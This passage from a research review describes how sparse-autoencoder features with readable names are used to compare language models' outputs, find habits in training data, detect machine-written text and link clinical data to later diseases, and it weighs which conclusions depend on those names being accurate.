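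Jiang and colleagues compared Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each with nine other models, and the SAE hypotheses passed more often than the baselines' in these comparisons. They passed about equally often in two two-way comparisons, one between LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, the model it was built from, and the other between Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a line in its prompt about being evaluated or deployed. Across the three many-model comparisons, 10 SAE hypotheses and 9 from the summarising baseline passed, but in the two-way comparisons the SAE had 15 and the baseline 23. The SAE's main advantage was that it found larger differences.

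| Tokens used to generate hypotheses | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without the extra prompt line | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The toolkit saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because it can reuse each answer's features in every comparison, while the baselines have to process the answers again. The figures leave out the final judging, which is the same for all three methods, and combine tokens from models that may have different prices. For a single comparison of two collections, the baseline is a reasonable choice. When Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on film descriptions with known genres, a language model that read both sets scored 0.90 for similarity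 to the right answer, against 0.75 for the SAE.

Grok 4 invited further conversation more than the other models. It ended with an open offer of help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second, and it was also more likely to ask for context. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket, Grok 4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned, answered under two interpretations, and asked for more detail if neither was right. The toolkit found this habit without anyone specifying it in advance. But the clustering baseline found the same habit, with the same 46-point gap, so the finding doesn't show that SAEs detect things that a language model misses.

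In 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open model, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The feature names made little sense together, so Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. It also used the phrase in answers to some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a named character. A language-model baseline had not found the correlation.

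The judging step can confirm a misleading description, and the LLaVA-Next comparison probably contains an example. LLaVA-Next sometimes adds stray sentences, such as "nobody likes a dirty talker" after refusing a request. In one place, Jiang and colleagues describe these as nonsensical artifacts like "everybody" or "nobody". But their list of hypotheses includes appeals to "common or collective knowledge", which passed with a gap of 16 points and probably refers to the same glitch. If so, the judge confirmed a description that presents a malfunction as a style of argument.

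The toolkit's other uses also benefit from choosing features by name. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using only features related to reasoning, which grouped the solutions by how they were written, such as step by step with "first" and "then". Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. In a search for texts in which a model is stuck in a loop, the SAE features returned a text that repeated itself, while ordinary embeddings returned one about loops. A wrong name would directly harm both results, because the toolkit uses the names to decide which features to look at.

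### Detecting machine-written text

Dugan and colleagues wanted named features because a student or job applicant accused of using AI can't contest a score that comes without reasons. They trained their detectors on 610,000 English documents from the COLING collection, written by people and by 41 language models, and built three versions on Gemma 2 2B. The simplest uses published SAEs unchanged, and the second adapts them to the training documents. For the third, they first trained Gemma itself as a detector, then adapted the SAEs to that detector.

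The table compares the three versions with the black-box detector (Gemma trained directly), a classifier that uses about 930 grammatical and stylistic measures, and Binoculars, a ready-made detector. The SAE versions use only features whose names passed the 0.7 score threshold. The last two columns give the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

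| Detector | F1, same sources as training | F1, COLING test | F1, RAID test | Caught, COLING test | Caught, RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 53% | 75% |
| Stylistic measures | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Binoculars | 73.1 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 60% | 79% |
| Published SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 61% | 79% |
| Adapted SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89% | 84% |
| Adapted SAEs on the black box | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 49% | 65% |

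The black-box detector is best on familiar texts and much worse on new ones. The version built on it has the same weakness, so it is more useful for explaining the black box than for improving on it. The adapted SAEs on the ordinary Gemma model are the most reliable on new texts, which are the ones a detector has to handle. It isn't clear that the SAEs cause this reliability, because the comparison includes no plain classifier on the ordinary model's activations. Plain classifiers did slightly better than SAE features in the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

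On academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, which made Dugan and colleagues suspicious. The names helped to explain it:

| Name of the feature | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "see" used to point the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
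| "seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

A list of signs of machine writing made in advance might have included "thorough", but probably not double colons. The double colons probably reflect the prompt or one model's formatting, and a different model might not use them. Dugan and colleagues don't think formatting cues are always illegitimate, and let whoever runs the detector decide which to keep. The version with published SAEs has a different problem on the COLING texts, where its strongest features respond to things like HTML attributes and software licences. These reveal more about where a text came from than about who wrote it.

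### Clinical data

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, apply the same idea to abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained one SAE for each kind of data on embeddings from existing models, which gave 4,285 features, and tested each feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. After a Bonferroni correction, 4,463 of the 604,185 pairs were significant, involving 397 features. When they applied the unchanged SAEs to other patients, 69% of the associations held in another group from the same site and 74% held at a different site. A feature named for liver cirrhosis and varices predicted liver cancer in all four patient groups. Holland and colleagues report that the names also held up in the other groups, but the 69% and 74% figures are based on activations, so they don't test the names.

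### Which conclusions need the right name

| Conclusion | Calculated from | If the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32 features keep 67% of the reward model's signal | Activations | Nothing changes |
| LMArena voters dislike refusals | Activations | Voters dislike something else |
| Grok 4 invites further conversation | A judge applying the description | Still true, though the feature may detect something else |
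| The adapted detector is best on new texts | Activations | Almost nothing changes |
| A peer review looks machine-written because of "thorough" | Activations, explained by the name | The explanation is false |
| A cirrhosis feature predicts liver cancer | Activations | The prediction holds, but doctors would look for the wrong sign |

WIMHF compares datasets using GPT-5-mini's judgements of 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it in HH-RLHF. These results hold for jokes as GPT-5-mini identifies them, even if the original sparse autoencoder feature responded to something else.

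Acting on a feature's name can also test whether the name is accurate. If the strongest "refusal" pairs had been about response length, swapping their labels probably would not have improved the safety score so much. The Tulu 3 experiment was a similar test, because the new prompts would not have produced the phrase if the hypothesis had been wrong. Dugan and colleagues' rewriting experiments do the same for the detector. Their average results are enough to choose between detectors, but an accused student can't use them to check whether the reason given for a particular decision is correct.
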